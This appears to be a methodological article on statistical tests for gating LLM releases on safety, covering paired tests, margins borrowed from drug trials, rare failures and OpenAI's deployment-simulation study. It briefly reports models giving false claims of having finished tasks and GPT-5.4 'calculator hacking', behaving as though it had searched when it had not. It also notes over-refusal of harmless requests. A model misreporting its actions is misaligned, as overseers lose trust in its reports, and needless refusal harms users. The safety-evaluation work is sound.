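The permutation test also works for graded scores, such as a rating of how harmful an output is. On a test of truthfulness, a 4-bit version of Llama 8B scored about 4 points lower than the original on a continuous scale, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Converting each score to pass or fail raised the p-value to 0.042. A developer whose grader gives ratings should therefore compare the ratings directly.

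### Dropping prompts that never flip

McNemar's test ignores prompts on which the versions agree, so 24 newly unsafe prompts out of 36 flips give a p-value of 0.033 whether the suite has 2,000 prompts or 200. Kübler and colleagues therefore advise saving time by removing prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in the answers, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions still contained 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by a 4-bit version.

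This rule is riskier for a safety suite. Most prompts get a safe output every time, so it would remove most of the suite and leave mainly prompts on which the baseline already fails sometimes. A candidate that started to comply with requests the baseline always refused could then pass. Such flips are also the least likely to be noise. Kübler and colleagues tested modified copies of one model, and a newly trained version could fail on different prompts. A trimmed suite is useful for quick checks during development, but the release gate should use the full one.

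Trimming also changes the scale of the results. On 200 prompts, 12 extra unsafe outputs are a rise of 6 percentage points instead of 0.6, so the developer would also have to adjust the margin.

### Paired tests of safety

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare how often the same model refuses harmful requests with and without access to tools. Access to tools led to significantly fewer refusals in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three sets of requests. The least clear case was Kimi K2.5 on one set. With tools, it stopped refusing 236 requests and started refusing 192 others, so 428 flips produced a net change of only 44 (p = 0.038).

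*SafeStart* (2026) studies whether a cheaper way of running some models makes them less safe, applying the exact test to 472 harmful requests. Rerunning the original models with the prompts in a different order produced a net change in harmful responses of up to 2.75 percentage points, or 13 requests.

### Prompts that come in groups

McNemar's test assumes that flips are independent, which is often false for a safety suite because rewordings of one incident may all flip together.

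Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which treat each group of related prompts as one unit. To calculate one for a paired comparison, the developer scores each prompt +1 if it is newly unsafe, −1 if newly safe and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average score from each score. The developer then adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts.

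Suppose the 2,000 prompts in the running example are ten rewordings of each of 200 incidents. If every flip belongs to a different incident, the standard error is still 0.30 points. If instead the 24 newly unsafe prompts are four rewordings each of six incidents, and the 12 newly safe prompts are four rewordings each of three others, the standard error doubles to 0.60 points and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.033 to about 0.16. Results changed on only nine incidents, six of them for the worse, and getting six or more heads in nine coin tosses is not unusual.

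Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how grouping affects the variation in scores between sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem in a set came from a different template and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

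Clustered methods don't fully solve this when there are few groups. Qiu tried a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing templates at random from the results. With ten templates, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. It worked better to estimate from earlier data how similar the problems within a template were, then widen the interval by

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

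Here *m* is the number of problems per group, and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten problems per template and a *ρ* of 0.74, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide.

Grouping doesn't always matter that much. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, *ρ* was only about 0.04. Both figures are for a single model's score. The *ρ* for the difference between two versions may be lower, because some of what prompts in the same group share cancels out. A developer can estimate it from comparisons of previous releases.

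### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a rise of a given size. In the notation used earlier for repeated runs, and adapted to a one-sided test, it is

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × (*V* + *W*A / *K*A + *W*B / *K*B) / *δ*²

*δ* is the rise to be detected. *W*A and *W*B are the variances between repeated runs for the two versions, and *K*A and *K*B are the numbers of runs per prompt. *V* is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the versions. The two *z* values come from the bell curve: 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. Miller's version is two-sided, so it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

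With one run per prompt, the expression in the middle is almost equal to the flip rate, the share of prompts that flip. It was 1.8% in the running example. The table shows the number of independent prompts needed for 80% power:

| True rise | 1.8% of prompts flip | 5% flip | 10% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,110 | 3,090 | 6,180 |
| 0.5 points | 4,450 | 12,400 | 24,700 |
| 0.3 points | 12,400 | 34,300 | 68,700 |

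Halving the rise to be detected quadruples the number of prompts needed. More flips also require more prompts, because flips that cancel out add noise. Kübler and colleagues point out that no single test size works in general, since the flip rate depends on the models. Raising the power to 90% takes about 39% more prompts. With only a few dozen flips, the exact test needs somewhat more prompts than the table shows. Groups of related prompts also increase the number needed, and with the clustered flips in the example above, every figure would be four times as large.

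The developer in the running example runs 2,000 prompts once each, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.75 points. If the candidate varies between runs as much as the baseline, running each prompt ten times would give the same chance of detecting a rise of about 0.47 points. Running 5,000 prompts once each would do as well with a quarter of the outputs, though someone would have to write 3,000 good new prompts.

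### Small suites

Miller's standard errors and sample sizes rely on the *central limit theorem*, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unreliable for suites with fewer than a few hundred prompts. In an extreme case, if a model produces no unsafe outputs in 20 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the developer knew the unsafe rate exactly.

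One study simulated 80,000 test results, each with between 3 and 100 questions, so the true rates were known. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The bootstrap was also unreliable. When two models answered the same small set of questions, none of the non-Bayesian methods tested came close to the stated confidence level.

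For a single model, they recommend Wilson's interval or a *Bayesian* one. A Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, which is how likely each possible rate is thought to be before the test, and updates it with the results. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Their main simulations drew the true rates from the prior, which favours the Bayesian methods. But when they varied the distribution, those methods still generally did at least as well as the standard ones.

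A simple Bayesian calculation for the running example uses only the flips and a prior that treats every split between newly unsafe and newly safe prompts as equally likely. Since 24 of the 36 flips were newly unsafe, the probability that the candidate has a higher unsafe rate than the baseline is about 98%. Unlike a p-value, this figure is the probability that the candidate is less safe, but it depends on the prior. If most of the developer's past updates barely changed the unsafe rate, a prior that reflected this would give a lower figure.

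In a paired comparison, the number of flips matters more than the number of prompts. The running example has 2,000 prompts but only 36 flips, so the bell curve gives a p-value of 0.023 when the exact value is 0.033. The gap is wider on a suite of 200 prompts where four become unsafe and none become safe. The bell curve gives 0.022, which would block the candidate, while the exact test gives (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625, which would release it. With four flips or fewer, the exact test cannot reach the 5% level, so a gate based on it would release every candidate, however bad the newly unsafe outputs were.

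## How much worse counts as a regression

McNemar's test on the running example gave a p-value of 0.033, so the candidate's unsafe rate has probably risen. But the developer decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 1 percentage point, and the p-value would be the same whatever margin the developer had chosen.

### Three tests of the same data

A gate can be built on any of three tests:

- A *difference test*, such as McNemar's, checks for evidence of any rise. Its null hypothesis is that the unsafe rate has not gone up, and the gate blocks the candidate if the data reject that.
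- A *minimum-effect test* checks for evidence of a rise beyond the margin. Its null hypothesis is that any rise is within the margin, and the gate blocks the candidate if the data reject that.
- A *non-inferiority test* checks for evidence that any rise is smaller than the margin. Its null hypothesis is that the rise is at least as large as the margin, and the gate releases the candidate only if the data reject that.

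The one-sided 95% bounds give the result of each test. In the running example, the estimated rise is 0.6 points, with a lower bound of 0.1 and an upper bound of 1.1.

| Test | Evidence it needs | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Lower bound above 0 | 0.1, so yes | Block |
| Minimum-effect | Lower bound above 1 | 0.1, so no | Release |
| Non-inferiority | Upper bound below 1 | 1.1, so no | Do not release yet |

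The data are consistent with a rise of 0.2 points and with a rise of just over 1 point. Given that uncertainty, a developer using the minimum-effect test would release the model, while one using the non-inferiority test would wait.

Suppose the developer adds 2,000 new prompts and the results keep the same proportions, with 48 prompts newly unsafe and 24 newly safe out of 4,000. The estimated rise is still 0.6 points, but the standard error falls from 0.30 to 0.21 and the bounds move to 0.25 and 0.95. The candidate now passes the non-inferiority test, but it is also measurably worse than the baseline, since the p-value from McNemar's test has fallen to about 0.003.

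The two results are compatible, because the candidate is probably less safe by an amount smaller than the margin. The pass supports only the claim that the candidate is less than 1 point worse, not that it is "no less safe than its predecessor". If users sent a million prompts like those in the suite, a rise of 0.6 points would mean 6,000 more unsafe outputs.

### Where the non-inferiority test comes from

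The test comes from drug trials. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidance for drug regulators, generally considers it wrong to give patients a placebo when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. A company with a new drug for such a disease therefore compares it with the existing treatment, and has to show only that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin.

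The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by the margin or more. The company rejects it if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below the margin. In one of the FDA's examples, the new drug is measurably worse but still meets the standard, like the candidate with the doubled data.

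The FDA uses a two-sided 95% interval, which puts the upper bound 1.96 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645. With that interval, the upper bound for the doubled data is 1.02 points, so the candidate narrowly fails. A developer therefore has to choose both the confidence level and the margin before seeing the results.

The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. Regulators decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the company had to rule out a rise in deaths of 1.05 points. The trial did so, and the FDA approved the drug.

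The argument is that the new drug works because it is close to the old one, which earlier trials showed to be effective. A developer reasons the same way when extending the baseline's safety case to the candidate, and both arguments depend on the old evidence still being valid. The FDA notes that the effect of some heart failure drugs is now uncertain because other medicines have come into standard use since the original trials. Similarly, if users have found new ways to get unsafe answers since the developer last assessed the baseline, a candidate close to the baseline may not be safe enough.

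The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work and explicitly makes no recommendations about using the method to assess their safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers trials that aim to show that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. The margin in these trials is based on how much extra risk is acceptable, which is closer to what a release gate does.

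### Who has to prove what

In a non-inferiority test, the developer assumes that the candidate has regressed until the data show otherwise. The 5% error rate therefore limits missed regressions, whereas in a difference test it limits false alarms. In both tests, the rate of the other kind of error depends on the size of the suite.

The table shows roughly how often each gate would release a candidate if 1.8% of prompts flip, as in the running example.

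| Prompts | True rise | Difference test releases | Non-inferiority test releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 98% | 53% |
| 500 | 1 point | 63% | 8% |
| 2,000 | None | 96% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 5% | 6% |

With 2,000 prompts, the two gates treat these candidates almost identically. With 500, the difference test releases most candidates that are a full point worse, while the non-inferiority test blocks almost half of those that haven't changed. (The 8% and 6% are above the intended 5% because the bell-curve formula is unreliable when there are few flips.) If a developer switches to a non-inferiority test but keeps a small suite, the gate will block candidates it used to approve, because the suite never had enough prompts to support those approvals.

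For the same reason, "no statistically significant regression" means little when it comes from a small suite. Suppose the candidate's unsafe rate has risen from 2% to 4%, because 2.6% of prompts have become unsafe and 0.6% have become safe. A difference test on 200 prompts would miss this about 70% of the time, and it would find no significant regression in an unchanged candidate about 99% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely for an unchanged candidate as for one whose unsafe rate has doubled.

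Those 200 prompts also could not support a non-inferiority claim with a 1-point margin, even if none of them flipped. If 1% of prompts had become unsafe and none had become safe, a suite of 200 would still contain no flips 13% of the time.

The developer can calculate how many prompts the test needs with Miller's formula, setting the difference to detect to the gap between the true rise and the margin. With a 1-point margin and a flip rate of 1.8%, an unchanged candidate needs about 1,110 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that is truly 0.6 points worse is only 0.4 points inside the margin, so it needs about 7,000 for the same chance.

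### Careless testing makes two versions look alike

A non-inferiority test protects the developer from small samples but not from bad measurement. The FDA warns that sloppiness is a particular problem in these trials. If patients skip pills or doctors record outcomes badly, the two drugs look more alike than they are. Such errors tend to make a trial fail when it is meant to show that a drug is better, but they can make a non-inferiority trial succeed.

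The same happens with a gate. Suppose the true rise is 1.2 points, which is a regression, but the grader misses half of all unsafe outputs from both versions. The measured rise would be about 0.6 points, and with 4,000 prompts the candidate could pass. Every candidate would pass if the grader marked everything safe, or if the requests were so easy to refuse that neither version ever failed.

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its *assay sensitivity*. Since 1985, US regulations have required companies to assess it, because two drugs can look similar whether both work or neither does. The most direct check is to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo, but this is often unethical. Release gates don't have this problem, because developers can include a clearly less safe version of the model in every test in place of the placebo. They need such a version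 anyway to check that the gate catches regressions.

The European Medicines Agency advises against filling in missing results for both groups from the same distribution, because this makes the groups look more alike. A developer would be doing much the same thing by giving the candidate's crashed runs the baseline's scores.

### Choosing the margin

No formula sets the margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the 2025 draft is meant to replace, states that no rule covers every situation and requires companies to justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds. EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the drug industry, objected that the FDA's 2010 draft relied on a subjective decision that people often did not understand well. The FDA's final version did not offer a new definition, according to Citeline's *Final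 Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

Regulators are clearer about what doesn't justify a margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft advises companies that can't run a trial large enough to rule out a meaningful difference to acknowledge this rather than invent a wider margin that they can meet. A developer whose 500-prompt suite gives an upper bound of 1.6 points should therefore not set the margin at 2 just because its model would pass. The agency also strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial, since it is hard to prove that the results did not influence the change.

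A developer may also want a wider margin because the new model is better in other ways. In drug trials, the FDA allows a wider margin if the company has shown that the drug has an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European Medicines Agency's draft rules out widening the margin for an advantage that is only assumed when the trial is planned, and leaves the trade-off to the overall assessment of benefits and risks. The European approach seems better for a release gate, because if the developer widens the safety margin for a more capable model, the test result won't show that the developer accepted extra harm in exchange for capability.

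Borrowing the "keep half the benefit" rule would also be a mistake. Suppose a model without safety training gives unsafe outputs on 90% of prompts and the baseline on 2%. A candidate that kept half of that improvement could give unsafe outputs on 46%. The European Medicines Agency similarly says that when a drug has a large effect, losing a large share of the benefit may be unacceptable even if much of it remains.

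Margins can be absolute or relative. The 1-point margin in the running example is absolute and allows the unsafe rate to rise by half, from 2% to 3%. On a topic where the baseline fails 0.1% of the time, the same margin would allow the rate to rise to 1.1%, 11 times the baseline. A relative margin of 50% avoids this but can be too loose on topics with high rates. On Larsen's copyright requests, where models complied 45.9% of the time, it would allow a rise of 23 points. One solution is to set both and apply whichever is smaller.

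Relative margins are also harder to meet, because the baseline's rate is an estimate. With the doubled data, the candidate's rate minus 1.5 times the baseline's rate is −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.27 points and an upper bound of 0.04 points. Because that bound is above zero, the candidate narrowly fails the 50% margin. It passes the 1-point margin, even though the two margins are equal at a baseline rate of exactly 2%. On the topic with a 0.1% rate, a 50% margin is 0.05 points. Even if only 0.1% of prompts flipped, an unchanged candidate would need about 25,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

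A single margin for all unsafe outputs also treats swearing and instructions for hurting someone as equally bad. Suppose that 6 of the 24 newly unsafe outputs in the running example were dangerous instructions, and that the other 18 and all 12 newly safe prompts involved swearing. The overall rise is still 0.6 points, but dangerous instructions went up by 6 with no offsetting improvements, and that rise alone has a p-value of 0.016. It equals 0.3 points, which would be three times a margin of 0.1 points for dangerous outputs.

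*RADE* separates harms that have a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe harms that can only be ranked. Severe harms get a fixed limit on their probability, and no gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding it. The limit should also hold for each affected group, because the average can be acceptable even when the failure rate is much higher for some users.

A fixed ceiling of this kind is useful alongside the comparison with the baseline. With the comparison alone, a candidate as bad as a bad baseline would pass, and safety could decline slowly over successive releases. A ceiling alone would let a very safe model get much worse in one release, as long as it stayed under the limit. The ceiling also needs a confidence bound. The candidate's 2.6% is below a ceiling of 3%, but its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.3% by Wilson's formula, so the developer can't yet claim to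 have met the ceiling.

### The case for a zero margin

Some developers may not want to accept any increase in harm, because it is hard to explain to someone harmed by a model that the developer had planned for a small increase. A margin of zero also removes the subjective choice that EFSPI complained about, and it is the only margin that matches the claim "no less safe".

A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is a test for improvement, so an unchanged candidate would pass only 5% of the time, however large the suite. A very small margin is possible in principle but needs a very large suite. At a flip rate of 1.8%, a margin of 0.1 points requires about 111,000 prompts to give an unchanged candidate an 80% chance of passing.

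A difference test nominally has a zero margin, since it blocks any rise it detects. In effect, though, the testing budget sets the margin, because the smallest rise the test can detect depends on the size of the suite. With nine flips on 500 prompts, it blocks only if the observed rise is at least 1.4 points. With 36 flips on 2,000 prompts, the threshold is 0.6 points, and on 50,000 prompts it would be about 0.1 points.

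A zero margin makes sense when a release is meant to fix a safety problem, because the developer can reasonably require evidence that the unsafe rate on the relevant prompts has fallen. For other releases, stating a small margin is more honest than claiming no increase when the data can't support that.

### Changed answers and worse answers

A non-inferiority test is one-sided, because a candidate that is much safer than the baseline should pass. A two-sided *equivalence test* requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin in both directions, so a big improvement would fail. Drug regulators use equivalence tests when a company claims that its product has the same effect as an existing one. A developer might use one for a change that should not affect behaviour, such as moving the same model to new hardware, since a large change in either direction would suggest a fault.

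Some changes in a new model are improvements, as were 12 of the 36 flips in the running example. The drift statistic in *RADE* counts changes in both directions, so it can't serve as the test for a regression. It also misses some changes, because it records only the type of outcome. If both versions answer a medical question but only the candidate's answer is dangerous, the statistic shows no change. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of the answers as well.

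The unsafe rate can also stay the same while behaviour gets worse. Suppose rude responses count as unsafe. If the responses to 12 prompts changed from safe to dangerous and the responses to 12 others changed from rude to polite, the net rise would be zero. The unsafe rate could also fall because the candidate refuses almost everything, including harmless requests. It would then pass a non-inferiority test on the unsafe rate, so the developer needs a separate measure of unnecessary refusals.

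### When the result is inconclusive

Combining the minimum-effect and non-inferiority tests gives a gate with three verdicts:

- *Release* if the upper bound is below the margin.
- *Block* if the lower bound is above the margin.
- *Inconclusive* if the margin lies between the two bounds.

The running example is inconclusive because the margin of 1 lies between the bounds of 0.1 and 1.1. The baseline should stay in use until the developer has more evidence. Otherwise, the developer could use an inconclusive result to release a candidate without enough testing.

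A gate with only one margin has no second limit that could justify rounding 1.1 down to 1. The FDA does allow some flexibility when a bound slightly exceeds the margin that doctors chose as clinically acceptable, provided that the bound is still well below the larger margin at which the drug might have no effect at all. If the developer wants a grey area, they should write it into the rule beforehand.

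The usual next step is to run more prompts. A candidate that is truly 0.6 points worse needs about 7,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, so the developer could plan to add 5,000 new ones. The plan should specify how many times the developer will check the results, because a developer who keeps adding prompts until the candidate passes will release too many regressions.

It also needs an end point. Testing a candidate that is truly 0.9 points worse would take about 111,000 prompts, and the result for one exactly at the margin would probably stay inconclusive no matter how many prompts the developer ran. If the budget runs out before the result is conclusive, the developer should not release the candidate.

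In the meantime, someone should read the 24 newly unsafe outputs. If several come from the same weakness, the developer can fix it and submit a new candidate, which would probably be cheaper than testing the old one further. If any are severe enough to break a fixed limit, the developer can block the candidate without waiting for more data.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a rule that looks a lot like a non-inferiority test. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,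 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Under the Code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for one of these risks. For that risk, the company then doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the company does this for every risk it has identified, it also doesn't have to send regulators an updated report every six months.

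The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the chapter was published. The company must also know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Its scores on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities must be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, although the company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably materially increase the risk.

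The benchmark condition could mean two things statistically. Suppose the reference model answers 160 of 400 questions about dangerous biology correctly and the new model answers 168, with 24 newly right and 16 newly wrong. The score rises by 2 points, but the p-value is 0.13. A company that reads "within a margin of error" as "not significantly higher" would consider the condition met. A company that applies a non-inferiority test would find an upper bound of 4.6 points on the rise, and would have to argue that a rise of that size is negligible.

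The rest of the Code favours the non-inferiority reading. It requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, and the company has to justify the claim in its report to regulators. Under the other reading, a smaller benchmark would make the claim easier to support, which is hard to reconcile with a safety margin. But the Code doesn't set a confidence level or define a negligible difference, so two companies could apply different standards to the same results.

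The benchmark condition also compares what the models can do, not how often they behave unsafely. A candidate could know as much biology as the baseline but refuse dangerous requests less often, and its benchmark scores would not show this. The condition about known differences should catch the problem if the company has compared the two models' refusal rates. Otherwise the company may not know of any difference, so the Code gives less protection here than a non-inferiority test of the unsafe rate would.

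## Rare failures and suites that no longer fail

The paired comparison depends on flips, the test cases that one version passes and the other fails. If neither version fails any case in a suite, there are no flips, and the developer has to judge the candidate from zero observed failures. This happens most often with the rarest failures, which may also be the most harmful.

### What zero failures prove

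Suppose the candidate gives no unsafe outputs on 3,000 independent prompts. If its true unsafe rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The exact binomial upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is at most 0.1%. The *rule of three* approximates this upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* prompts without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 prompts.

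If the prompts were typical of what users send, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 unsafe outputs per million conversations. A clean result is also weak evidence about which of two versions is safer. A version that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 prompts without a failure, and a version that fails twice as often has a 55% chance.

The rule assumes independent prompts. If the 3,000 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 300 incidents, they could provide as little evidence as 300 independent prompts, which would make the bound 1%. The bound also applies only to the whole set. If the developer divides the prompts equally among 20 topics, each topic has 150 prompts and a bound of 2%.

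In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a second version of a small open model to write a safer kind of password check. In 2,000 runs of each version, neither typically failed, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. Telling the two failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs.

### How many prompts a rare failure takes

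Suppose the baseline fails once in 10,000 prompts and the candidate twice. The usual power calculation, with 80% power, a one-sided 5% level and separate prompts for each version, gives

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 185,000 prompts per version

The developer would expect about 19 failures from the baseline and 37 from the candidate. Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed only if the two versions tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the candidate fails on every prompt the baseline fails on plus an equal number of others, between 60,000 and 70,000 prompts would be enough.

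| Unsafe rate | Prompts without a failure needed to rule out this rate | Prompts per version needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.85 million |

The middle column is optimistic because it assumes the test produces no failures. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit would get through that many prompts without a failure only 22% of the time.

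Real traffic is much larger than any of these suites. On a service with a million conversations a day, a doubling from 1 to 2 unsafe outputs in 10,000 adds 100 a day. In under five hours, the service would collect the 185,000 conversations needed to detect the change, but by then about 37 users would have received an unsafe output. At these rates, there is about a 55% chance that neither version fails on any prompt in the running example's 2,000-prompt suite.

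### Saturated suites

A suite is *saturated* when almost every version gets a near-perfect score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that browses the web and runs code, reports this problem in the company's standard test of requests for disallowed content. It says the test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes in system safety and performance". The agent's unsafe rate on this test rounded to zero in six of the eight categories and was 1.2% in the worst.

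Two models with near-perfect scores can still have very different failure rates. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of a school maths problem and ran small language models on them. Two of the models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but one failed on 0.025% of the variants and the other on 0.061%, 2.4 times as often. A standard benchmark would not have separated them. The same arithmetic applies to unsafe outputs.

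A saturated suite can still catch a serious fault, such as a candidate losing most of its refusals, so it is worth keeping as a quick check. To detect smaller regressions, the developer needs prompts that models still fail. OpenAI's replacement test uses long, multi-turn conversations chosen to be difficult. The agent and an earlier model, o3, had performed equally well on the old test. On the new one, the agent's unsafe rate for threatening harassment was 19.7% and o3's was 32.8%. If those were the true rates, about 140 prompts per model would be enough to detect the difference.

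With difficult prompts, the developer no longer measures how often users see failures. A rate of 19.7% on such prompts doesn't mean that the agent gives an unsafe answer to a fifth of its users. For a test of gender bias in the same report, OpenAI divided the score by ten because it judged the prompts to be about ten times as challenging as ordinary use. This adjustment is correct only if the same factor applies to every version and every kind of harm.

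Later figures from OpenAI suggest that no single factor converts failure rates on difficult prompts into rates in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares rates on the company's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, with rates in ChatGPT conversations. On the Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe outputs involving violence 16.9% of the time and unsafe sexual content 6.7% of the time. In ChatGPT conversations, the rates per 100,000 replies were 13.7 and 110.2. The conversion factor would be about 1,200 for violence and 60 for sexual content.

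A gate compares two versions, so it could work without the true rates if difficult prompts reliably showed the direction of change, but they don't always. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real use.

Difficult prompts are still necessary because people who want harmful output will search for prompts that work. Testing with difficult prompts is good for finding weaknesses, but estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a failure requires a representative sample.

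### Simulating a deployment before it happens

Williams and colleagues tested a way to get such a sample before release:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any that matter to their list.
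4. A grader with fixed instructions estimates how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations, and the researchers compare them with the forecast.

They applied this to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations had identifying details removed and came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The sample left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attachments. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, help with self-harm, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the data from real use.

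The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Williams and colleagues had only 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases and results from the difficult prompts were also available. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in the extremism category, where the unsafe rate was zero for every version, so even prompts designed to be hard could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

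The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. However, real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a method that only separated common problems from rare ones would also have a high correlation. Most forecasts were wrong by less than a factor of two to five, but a gate might need to detect a doubling.

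Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they had publicly preregistered, was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would equal GPT-5.2's. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which group a category will fall into.

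A second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a large improvement, but the problem became three times as common.

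To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations in the simulated environment. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in rates had to come from the environment. The largest errors did come from the environment, probably because the software that generated the simulated replies differed from the software in the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software problem.

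Simulation is harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then judged which runs were real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them. Guessing would give 50%.

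The study also found that misbehaviour rates vary from week to week even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, although updates to the product's instructions may explain some of it. This is another reason to run the baseline and the candidate on the same conversations.

People outside OpenAI don't have access to its conversations. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat were still right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, so it could be useful to outside auditors or companies with little traffic.

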